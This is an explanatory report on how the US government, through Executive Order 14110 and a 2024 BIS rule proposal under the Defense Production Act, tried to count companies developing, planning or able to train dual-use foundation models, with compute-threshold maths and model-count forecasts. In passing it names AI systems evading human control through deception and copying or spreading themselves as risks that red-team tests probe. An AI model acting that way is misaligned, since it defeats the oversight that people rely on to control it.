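# Counting the US companies that develop dual-use foundation models, plan to, or hold the hardware for it

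## What the US government wanted to count, and why

A dual-use foundation model is a large, broadly trained AI model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The term comes from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that built such models and from anyone holding a very large amount of computing hardware. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a standing reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS wrote there that it needed to know, among other things, how many US companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to develop them, or had the hardware to do so.

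### Developers, planners and hardware holders

That request covers three groups of companies, and a firm can belong to one of them without belonging to the others.

A developer is a company that trains a model, whether or not it owns the machines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has trained them largely on other companies' hardware. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's stock-market prospectus, that its main suppliers are the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic also signed a series of deals to use SpaceX's Nvidia chips. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so a company can be among the country's heaviest users of AI chips and still own few of them.

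CoreWeave, by contrast, is an American cloud company that rents out computing for AI. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, according to the Austrian business magazine trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). A company in this business has the hardware, but it is neither a developer nor a planner unless it also trains a large model of its own. The cloud start-up Lambda is in the same business. Kitson (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* that Lambda will supply Anthropic with computing power for six years.

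Some hardware holders are hardly companies in the everyday sense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes one in its case study *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Financiers created AI XPV Platform for a single transaction. It borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's AI chips that will draw more than a gigawatt of power, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It would be included in a count of legal entities that own enough chips to train a very large model, but not in a count of organizations that could decide next month to train one, because it has no researchers and has promised the chips to Anthropic.

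The example also shows that the word "have" is ambiguous. The executive order required reports from whoever would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, and it is not obvious whether a tenant with a five-year lease possesses the machines, or the landlord does, or both. The question is becoming more pressing. Forlini reported that around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing leases for data centers that partners will set up and manage on its behalf, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

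Companies that plan to develop a model are the hardest group to identify from outside. A start-up that has raised the money and reserved the chips, but has not begun training, may have no model and no hardware. The order covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a model, and BIS proposed to look six months ahead. Almost every existing developer is also planning its next model, so only planners not already on the list of developers add to the count.

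Some companies belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would count them more than once. Google, for example, would presumably appear in all three, since it trains the Gemini models, owns chips and rents computing to Anthropic. If ten companies were developers and twelve had the hardware, there could be anywhere from 12 to 22 distinct companies. BIS did not specify whether it wanted three figures or one combined total.

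"Company" meant any organized group of people, including universities, research centers and nonprofits. The reporting duty also applied to individuals in the United States and to the foreign branches of American organizations.

### The five elements of the definition

BIS took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. A model had to meet all five of these conditions:

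1. Its developer trained it on broad data, such as a large share of the public web, as opposed to chess games or X-ray images alone.
2. It generally uses self-supervision. The model learns by predicting pieces of the data itself, for instance the next word in a sentence, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
3. It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that determine its output. (Another name for them is weights.)
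4. People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
5. It is highly capable, or someone could easily modify it to become so, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful hacking through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. Safeguards did not exempt a model that had these abilities, even if they made it refuse every request for help with a weapon.

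Some of these conditions are much easier to check than others. A developer knows from its own design whether a model meets the first four, though "tens of billions" is imprecise and an outsider often cannot find out how many parameters a commercial model has. The fifth requires testing and then judgment about how easy a modification must be and how serious a risk must be, so two honest evaluators could disagree about the same model. A company that is still training a model cannot yet run the tests. This is presumably why the order placed the duty on those developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, and why it used a stand-in that a company can calculate in advance: whether training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

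The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that people often call these models "frontier AI", but the two labels only partly overlap. The frontier moves as the best models improve, while the five conditions are fixed. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 and has since fallen far behind would still be a dual-use foundation model if it met the conditions then, and each year more companies can build one like it.

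### Training, operations, clusters and H100-equivalents

Training is the process that produces a working model from a large amount of data. The model's parameters start out more or less random. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more text an enormous number of times. BIS defined training broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes the later stages known as fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training software adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. A company that refines someone else's finished model is therefore also training under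 BIS's definition.

Each step consists of arithmetic, mostly multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication or one addition, on whole numbers (an integer operation) or on numbers with a fractional part (a floating-point operation). BIS specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, in line with industry practice. A company that counted the pair as one would report about half the true figure.

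Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Training compute differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. The American company Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and it became the standard chip for AI work. It can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need 10^11 seconds, or more than three thousand years, to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand H100s running at full rated speed would need about twelve days. In practice they would take considerably longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

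The chips wait partly because they have to exchange results. Each chip works on a portion of the data or the model, and the portions must be combined before the next step can begin. A computing cluster is a set of machines joined by networking fast enough for them all to work on one training run. The rule's term was "transitively connected", meaning that every machine can reach every other, directly or through machines in between. The same number of chips scattered across offices with ordinary internet connections would have the same theoretical speed but be far less useful for training. Both the order and the proposed rule therefore set minimum networking and computing speeds for the clusters that holders had to report.

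Large companies often use several kinds of chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from both Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of one H100, so 40,000 chips that are each two and a half times as fast count as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the electric power capacity the company had disclosed for its data centers. The conversion is approximate because two chips can rank differently depending on the number format, and because it leaves out memory and networking.

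An H100-equivalent also measures only what hardware could do. The same chips can train a new model, run an existing one for customers, or rank advertisements. Epoch AI judged that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. So a large stock of chips is good evidence that a company holds the relevant hardware, but weak evidence that it develops dual-use foundation models.

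### Four reasons for counting

The legal basis for asking was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry to assess its capacity for national defense. BIS therefore tied all four of its reasons to the defense industry, even where the worry was plainly wider, as with terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

The first was supply. Manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more maneuverable and accurate, clean up the signals that satellites and radar receive, and speed up the detection of cyberattacks. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve such products further, and argued that American defense firms would need them to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needed to know whether enough of these models were being developed, or whether it should stimulate their development.

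A count alone is useful here. BIS assessed in the Federal Register notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposed thresholds for models and clusters, and the two ends of that range point to different policies. The Pentagon has a supply problem if there is one developer or none, but a market to buy from if there are 15. Even for supply, though, the count isn't enough, because BIS also wanted to decide whether to support "specific types of models" and so had to know what the companies were building. Fifteen developers of general chatbots might include none whose model a defense contractor could run on its own closed network.

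BIS was also concerned about reliability. It pointed out that a model that behaves unpredictably can cause accidents, which in defense work may injure or kill people. It wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different kinds of input and how they tested them. The number of companies has almost no bearing on how well each one did this.

BIS also asked for each developer's cybersecurity measures, resources and practices, because an enemy who can disable or manipulate a model can disable whatever depends on it. A count of companies helps a little in assessing security, since each additional company that holds a powerful model's weights is another place from which a thief could copy them. But the count doesn't show which companies a thief could break into.

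BIS's remaining reason was the risk of hostile use by foreign adversaries or non-state groups. To prepare for it, BIS wanted the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The tests it named examine whether a model can help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The results describe particular models, and one developer whose model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a more serious concern than a dozen developers whose models can't.

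For reliability, security and hostile use, the government needed a list of names more than a total, because it had to know whom to question. This affects which counting methods are good enough. An analyst can estimate from chip sales that about a dozen companies could train a model of a given size without being able to name them all. That estimate would help an official thinking about supply, but it would be of little help to one who has to send companies questions about red-team results.

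### From the order to its revocation

The federal effort to collect this information lasted less than fifteen months.

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports.
- January 26, 2024: BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models.
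- September 9, 2024: BIS issued the proposed rule, which would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports. The Federal Register printed it two days later, and BIS took comments until October 11.
- January 20, 2025: on returning to office, President Trump revoked the order. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled together in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and he confirmed its revocation to the Speaker of the House that March in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports. It left the Defense Production Act itself untouched.

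## The 2024 federal survey and the proposed quarterly reports

### What section 705 allows

A federal agency can compel companies to answer a survey only if a law gives it that power. BIS's power came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the president to obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The person doesn't have to be a defense contractor or a company. The president may also demand regular reports, make people keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

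The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, but the president decides this "in his discretion", so the condition excludes little. Two procedural conditions are more definite. A competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. Some AI developers now also report to state officials, so a company could try to resist a new federal survey by arguing that those officials already have adequate data.

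If someone defies a subpoena, a federal court can order them to comply and punish them for contempt if they still refuse. Willful failure to answer is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. For a large developer, the court order and possible prison term are more serious threats than the fine. Anthropic was spending about $10,000 on computing every 14 seconds in the second quarter of 2026.

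In return, companies can ask for confidential treatment of what they submit. Officials then may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it would treat everything companies submitted under the proposed rule as confidential. A count under section 705 would therefore mainly inform the government, and the public might see a total but probably not a list of names.

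### The survey of January 26, 2024

BIS sent out its survey two days before the executive order's deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at an event at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), she said the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make technology companies disclose models trained with a significant amount of computing power and provide information on their safety testing.

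Little else about the survey is public. BIS described it in two sentences in the notice of the proposed rule. The survey was mandatory and went to "companies identified as developing or planning to develop" such models. BIS did not explain in the notice how it had identified these companies, how many it had contacted, or how many turned out to be developers.

BIS could survey only the companies it had identified and put on its mailing list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. If BIS wrote to 20 companies and eight answered that they were neither training nor planning such a model, the count would have fallen to 12. BIS had no equally reliable way to find companies missing from the list. A start-up that had quietly raised money and reserved chips would have received no letter, and the results would not have revealed the omission unless a recipient happened to mention that company. The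 survey could therefore establish a minimum number of developers and planners, but not a maximum.

The 2024 survey probably missed most companies that had only the hardware, because BIS described the recipients as companies that were developing these models or planning to. Those companies may well have answered questions about their own clusters, but a cloud company that rented out machines and trained no models itself did not fit the description.

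### How the quarterly reports would have worked

Under the proposed rule, each company would have had to work out for itself whether the rule applied and then notify BIS, so BIS would no longer have had to find the companies. The rule would have applied to anyone who conducted a training run above a set amount of computing, or who acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster above a set speed. It would also have applied to anyone who planned to do either within six months.

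The notifications would have been due by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, and each would have started an exchange with BIS. For example, suppose BIS had put the rule into force at the start of 2025. An imaginary start-up called Quillback has never trained a large model and owns no cluster. In February its directors approve a training run above the threshold, to start on September 1 on rented machines.

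| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Quillback sends its first notification. It must list plans up to October 15, so it lists the September run. |
| April 28 | BIS sends its questions. The proposal set no deadline for this step. |
| May 28 | Quillback answers on the last of its 30 calendar days. |
| June 6 | BIS tells Quillback that its answers are incomplete. |
| June 20 | Quillback resubmits them, 14 days later. BIS could repeat this step until it was satisfied. |
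| June 24 | BIS asks Quillback to clarify one answer. |
| July 1 | Quillback replies within the seven days allowed. This was the only step at which the proposal mentioned extensions. |
| July 15 | Quillback sends its second notification, covering plans up to January 15, 2026. It adds a large cluster that it intends to buy in December. |
| September 1 | The training run starts. |
| October 15 | In its third notification, Quillback reports the run as under way and the purchase as still planned. |
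| December | The run ends and the cluster arrives. |
| January 15, 2026 | Quillback sends its fourth notification, covering the last quarter of 2025. |

BIS's questions had to cover four topics: the company's training activities and how it protected them, who owned and possessed the model's weights and how they protected them, the results of red-team tests, and anything else related to safety, reliability or national security. BIS could add other topics. A company with nothing new to report since its last filing could simply tell BIS so.

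Suppose that Quillback spends the next two years selling its model and trains nothing else of that size. It would still have to affirm to BIS every quarter that it had no applicable activities, starting on April 15, 2026 and ending with the seventh affirmation on October 15, 2027. After that it could stop until it had something to report. If it started planning another large run in the meantime, it would have to notify BIS, and the seven quarters would begin again.

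In those seven affirmations, Quillback would be reporting no activity while it still had a dual-use foundation model (if its model met the definition) and a cluster big enough to train another. The executive order covered anyone who would "possess" a large cluster, but the operative text of the rule covered only "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which are all events. Adding up the notifications in a given quarter would have given the number of companies with recent activity. To count the companies that had the hardware, BIS would have had to keep its own running list and decide when to take a company off it.

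BIS does not seem to have settled this point. In its explanation of the rule, it wrote that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to report, and that a company would keep filing as long as it met the requirements. A company that bought its cluster in 2023 would have to file under that description, but arguably not under the operative text unless it bought or built another one. BIS would presumably have clarified this in a final version.

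Because each notification covers plans for the next six months and notification dates are three months apart, BIS would first learn of a training run between three and six months before it starts, if the company plans early enough. A run due to start on October 10 would be in the April notification, but one due to start on October 20 would not appear until July. A company that decides quickly might never be counted as a planner. If Quillback had approved a run on April 16 and started it in May, BIS would have learned of it on July 15, when the run was under way or already over.

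It is also unclear when an idea becomes a plan. BIS defined twelve terms in the rule, but not "plan." A company's researchers may want to do a large run long before its directors approve the money, and the money may depend on undecided investors. Two companies at the same stage could honestly give different answers. The number of planners would therefore have been the least reliable of BIS's figures, even if every company had answered under threat of prosecution.

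The duty to come forward would have reached companies that were not on BIS's mailing list, an advantage over the survey. But it relied on companies knowing about the rule and calculating correctly. The proposal included no routine check for companies that did not come forward, although BIS could have subpoenaed or inspected a company it suspected.

### Who counted as a covered US person

The rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which meant any of the following:

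- a US citizen, wherever that person lived
- a lawful permanent resident
- an organization formed under the law of the United States or any place within it, including its foreign branches
- any individual located in the United States

The definition would cover universities, nonprofit laboratories and a Canadian programmer visiting Seattle. Read literally, it also covers each American employee who works on a large training run. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted a separate notification from every engineer, but it did not state that the employer's notification was enough.

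Foreign operations are harder to classify. The definition mentions foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. A branch is part of the company that runs it, so if an American developer opened an office in Paris without forming a French company, the developer would have to report the office's training runs. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity. On the plain wording, a subsidiary formed under British law, such as Google DeepMind in London, would not have been a covered US person, because it is not organized under American law.

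That would probably have made little difference to the total, because Google is an American company and would have had to report its own very large clusters. Its duty to report a model that its London subsidiary trained on Google's machines would have depended on which company was "conducting" the run, and BIS did not define that word either. If Google reported only its hardware, BIS would have counted it as a hardware holder and might have missed one of the country's leading developers.

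The gap would matter more for a company that did everything abroad. An American parent could have a foreign subsidiary train its models on machines rented from a foreign cloud company. The parent would then neither conduct a training run nor acquire a cluster. The American subsidiary of a Chinese or French developer, however, would be a covered US person, and would count as one of the US companies if it trained a large enough model, even though the people in charge were overseas.

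The definition also applied to each legal entity separately. A large technology group consists of many legal entities, and one may own the buildings, another the chips and a third the model. The proposal contained no instruction for a group to file together. If three members of one group had each filed a notification, BIS would have had to combine the notifications itself to count the group as one company.

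### Zero to 15 companies and 5,000 hours

By September 2024, more than seven months had passed since BIS sent a compulsory survey to every developer it could identify. Its published estimate was still that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, which left open the possibility that none did.

The purpose of the estimate explains part of this. Federal agencies have to consider whether a new rule would burden small businesses, and BIS produced the range to show that this one wouldn't. Under the standard it used, a small business had at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. BIS only had to establish that the affected companies were few and large, and an upper limit of 15 was enough for that.

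Secrecy may explain some of the rest. If BIS had learned from the survey that exactly two companies were above the threshold, publishing the number could have let competitors guess which two. But BIS could have published a narrower range without revealing which companies were in it. It also cited a public tally by Epoch AI to support its statement that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", which suggests that it had limited knowledge, or at least that it was not drawing on the survey.

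The range also combined two different quantities. If virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold, the number of companies that had trained such a model was at or near zero, but the number with a large enough cluster could have been much higher. BIS wrote that the companies exceeded the thresholds for "models and computing clusters", which could mean both thresholds or either. The estimate also left out companies that only planned to exceed a threshold. It therefore did not answer any of BIS's three questions, about developers, planners and hardware holders.

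BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, so it must have assumed at least one. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each per year, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. Spread over five, it is 1,000 hours each, about half of a full-time job. Either would be a small expense for a company that can afford a training run of this size. BIS did not publish the number of respondents it used for the estimate, which would have been a better guide to what it expected than the range.

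BIS expected the number of covered persons to grow as the technology advanced. It also expected to update the thresholds, which might limit that growth. Updating them would have been a sensible way to keep the reporting burden down, but it would have made counts from different years harder to compare. If the count had fallen from 12 companies to nine the next year, an outsider would have had to check whether three companies had left the field or BIS had raised the threshold.

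### Whether the Act authorizes such demands in peacetime

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. A common complaint is that presidents now use it for almost anything. In *The Defense Production Act*, published on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law for wartime mobilization has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention, and that administrations of both parties keep expanding what they mean by national defense. Grabow mainly criticizes subsidies, but the argument extends easily to reporting requirements. If the government can demand a software company's test results because software might one day be useful to the army, there is little it can't demand from anyone.

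This is difficult to turn into a legal objection because section 705 does not mention war or emergency. The president has the power whenever the Act is in force, and Congress has kept it in force, with occasional lapses, through decades of peace. Legislators can explicitly restrict a power to emergencies when they want to. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill, H.R. 7688, that would let the president put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders only during a declared emergency or disaster. The same bill would raise the maximum fine under the information power from $10,000 to $100,000, and its only new restriction on that power would stop the president from using the information collected to obtain sensitive personal data. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The vote suggests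 that neither party on that committee regards peacetime surveys as an abuse, though a pending bill is not evidence of what Congress meant in 1950 or 2003.

A narrower objection is that a chatbot sold to the public has nothing to do with national defense as the Act defines it. The definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity". BIS answered with its supply argument that defense manufacturers would need these models to stay competitive, and cited a finding in the Act that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense. BIS quoted only the first part of the definition. It could also have cited the next sentence, which adds protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws across many targets is plainly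 relevant to that.

BIS's answer is stronger for some of its questions than for others. Counting the American companies that can build an important technology is the kind of industrial study that Congress described in 2003. BIS usually surveys companies about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, and a question about training runs and clusters would fit among these. Red-team results are further from what BIS usually collects. BIS argued that the government needed them to know whether defense suppliers could rely on a model and whether enemies could misuse it. That argument is reasonable for a model that a defense supplier might buy, but weak for one that no supplier will use, where the government's real interest is in public safety.

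The reports were also new in having no end date. The law firm Skadden (2024) noted that BIS already had authority to conduct industry surveys, and that the rule would amend its survey regulations by adding "ongoing periodic reporting". A critic could argue that a permanent quarterly duty is regulation, because a study eventually ends. The government would reply that section 705 expressly allows the president to "require such reports and the keeping of such records", by regulation if necessary, and does not limit how often. The government's reading is the stronger one for a simple notification, but less clearly so for an open-ended set of follow-up questions every three months.

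Courts would have had to settle this if BIS had finalized the rule and a company had challenged it. A proposed rule is not binding, so companies did not have to comply with it.

### The rule and the Act since January 2025

The AGORA database's entry for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 15, 2024, lists the rule as proposed and not finalized. Nine weeks later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn the rule since, and no company has to send the agency quarterly reports on its training runs or clusters.

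BIS still has the legal power to survey companies, even though Executive Order 14110 is gone. It had also based the rule on the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order that delegates the Act's powers, and both remain in force. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, according to a Pentagon announcement carried by Newsroom America, the Commerce and Defense departments launched a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing (3D printing) in the defense industry. BIS could probably send AI companies a new survey on the same basis, without a new law and perhaps without a new executive order, but it would again have to decide first which companies to ask.

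Most of the Defense Production Act, including Section 705, expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950. The Act lapsed in October 2025 and came back into force that November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that a defense law of December 2025 then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026.

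A clause in the stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended the Act from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The information power is therefore in force in early December 2026, but it will expire within days unless Congress acts again. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, but it had no Senate counterpart as of mid-August.

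Even if the Act expired, the president's power to demand information might continue. Section 705 grants that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would mean until December 2028. A company could object that section 705 expires with the rest of the Act, but then the two-year clause would never have any effect, and courts usually avoid reading a law that way. A better objection would be that the information has to serve the administration of the Act, and there is little left to administer once the Act has lapsed.

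## Using training compute to decide who is a developer

Under the rule BIS proposed in 2024, a company could have told whether it was a developer just by calculating whether any of its current or planned training runs exceeded 10^26 operations.

### Why the government chose compute

Training compute is measurable. A developer rents chips by the hour or owns them, so its records show how many it used and for how long. Anyone working from those records should get close to the same total.

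A developer also knows early how much compute a model's training will take. It chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before it starts, because those choices determine the cost. A government that wants to know about a model six months ahead, as BIS did, can request few other numbers that early.

The link between compute and danger is looser. It starts from scaling laws, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as among the most critical empirical findings in the field. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts its training data. Loss falls predictably as developers increase the model's size, the amount of data and the compute, following a straight line on a graph with both axes in powers of ten. Models that predict text better also tend to reason, program and answer questions better. The policy paper *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that many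 of these abilities, such as automated hacking, are useful for both good and harmful purposes, so more capable models bring more risk. It also advises regulators to update their thresholds over time and to use other measures alongside them.

The government set the threshold above every model that existed when President Biden signed the order in October 2023. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset estimated to exceed 10^26 operations of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The government intended the test to cover the next generation of models and assumed that developers would keep improving them mainly by using larger training runs.

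### Two ways to calculate it

One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.67 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or almost exactly 10^26.

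The factor of six already follows BIS's rule of counting each multiply-add pair as two operations. A company that counted each pair as one would put a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations at 7.5 × 10^25, below the threshold.

The formula counts only active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process a given token. In many large models, each token passes through only part of the network, so a model with eight trillion parameters might have one trillion active. Training it would take about as much compute as training an ordinary model with one trillion parameters. The "tens of billions" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, however, refers to all the parameters a model contains.

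The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a company runs 30,000 H100s, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilization. The chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 96 days.

A developer can do both calculations and compare the results, but an outsider usually has to guess at least one input in each. Peak speed is easy to get wrong because it depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the order counted both kinds of operation equally. The same 30,000 chips could therefore perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in the same 96 days if they used 8-bit numbers. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the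 ratio is 4.4, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. Someone who knew exactly which chips a company had used, and for how long, could still misjudge whether it had crossed the threshold.

### What belongs in the total

BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and this matters more now than in 2024. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to favor what scored well. Developers used to use little compute on this stage compared with pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text, but some now use a great deal.

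The formula needs adjusting for this stage, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six. A model with 10^12 active parameters might use 6.5 × 10^25 operations in pretraining, then write and learn from 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempts. The learning adds 3 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. The writing adds another 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. The company's status as a developer therefore depends on whether writing the attempts is part of a process by which the model "learns from data". It probably is, since the model cannot learn this way without them, but a company near the threshold would have reason to argue otherwise.

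For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the executive order set a separate level of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. A hundred H100s at 40 percent utilization would reach it in about 29 days, which a university could manage. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the biological level and about a 45th of the general one. A count that uses both levels will therefore include organizations that have little in common with chatbot makers, and it would be sensible to report the two groups separately.

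### Forecasts of how many models will pass

If developers kept making their training runs larger, more models would pass a fixed compute threshold each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many by projecting the world's training compute for each year up to 2028 and dividing it among larger and smaller models as developers had in the past.

One forecast gives 90 percent intervals of 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26. It also projects that each year will add more of these models than the year before.

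Epoch AI approached the question from the top of the range. It projected the size of the largest training run in each year from the money invested, the performance each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumed that the other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, drew a sample of models from that distribution, and counted those above the line. Epoch AI did this for three scenarios:

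| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The two forecasts agree fairly well. If Epoch AI's median grows at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches roughly 120 models at the start of 2029, which is inside Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both forecasts extrapolate from past trends in compute and would both be wrong if those trends broke. Epoch AI's own scenarios differ almost ninefold by 2030.

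Epoch AI also counted only "notable" models, meaning those that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used, very expensive or historically important. This restriction excludes few models near the frontier but many far below it. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 operations, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of them notable.

### A threshold that moves with the largest run

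Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little or no upward trend. A regulator with a fixed staff would find that much easier to manage than a list that keeps growing.

Epoch AI used nearly the same category as an input, counting notable models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median was only three such models a year, and its median scenario had 11 in 2030. The two groups' figures differ too much to justify planning an office around 15, but both suggest that a threshold set relative to the largest run would select few models.

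With a relative line, though, a company can drop out of the count because a competitor trained a larger model. Suppose the largest run so far is 5 × 10^26, so the line is at 5 × 10^25, and a company has trained one model with 10^26. The next year a competitor completes a run 4.6 times as large as the record, which is the annual growth Epoch AI assumed in its median scenario. The line rises to 2.3 × 10^26 and the company is no longer counted, although its model is as capable as before and still meets the definition.

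A relative threshold is also hard for a company to apply to itself, because it needs to know the size of the largest training run, which is usually a competitor's secret. The government could publish the threshold each year, but if it were set at a tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten to learn that run's size. Rounding the published figure would help somewhat.

### From models to companies

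None of these forecasts is a forecast of the number BIS wanted. They count models worldwide, and BIS wanted American companies.

Suppose that 30 models have passed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, and that foreign companies trained ten of them. The remaining 20 could belong to 20 American companies with one model each or to two companies with ten each. A more plausible split might be eight companies, four with four models each and four with one each. A leading company may train several large models a year, so the number of models can grow quickly while the number of developers hardly changes. In its conservative scenario, Epoch AI assumed that only one or two developers would keep investing at the highest level, and it still projected 61 models above 10^26 by 2030.

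The number of models depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counted one model per new pretraining run. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by further training its V3 model, so Epoch AI counted them as one. The count would be higher under a law that covered every released variant. Counting companies avoids this problem if each variant comes from the company that trained the original. If a different company makes the variant, someone has to decide whether that company is also a developer.

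### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published evidence that the test no longer identifies the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed the company's pretraining losses and reported that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capabilities.

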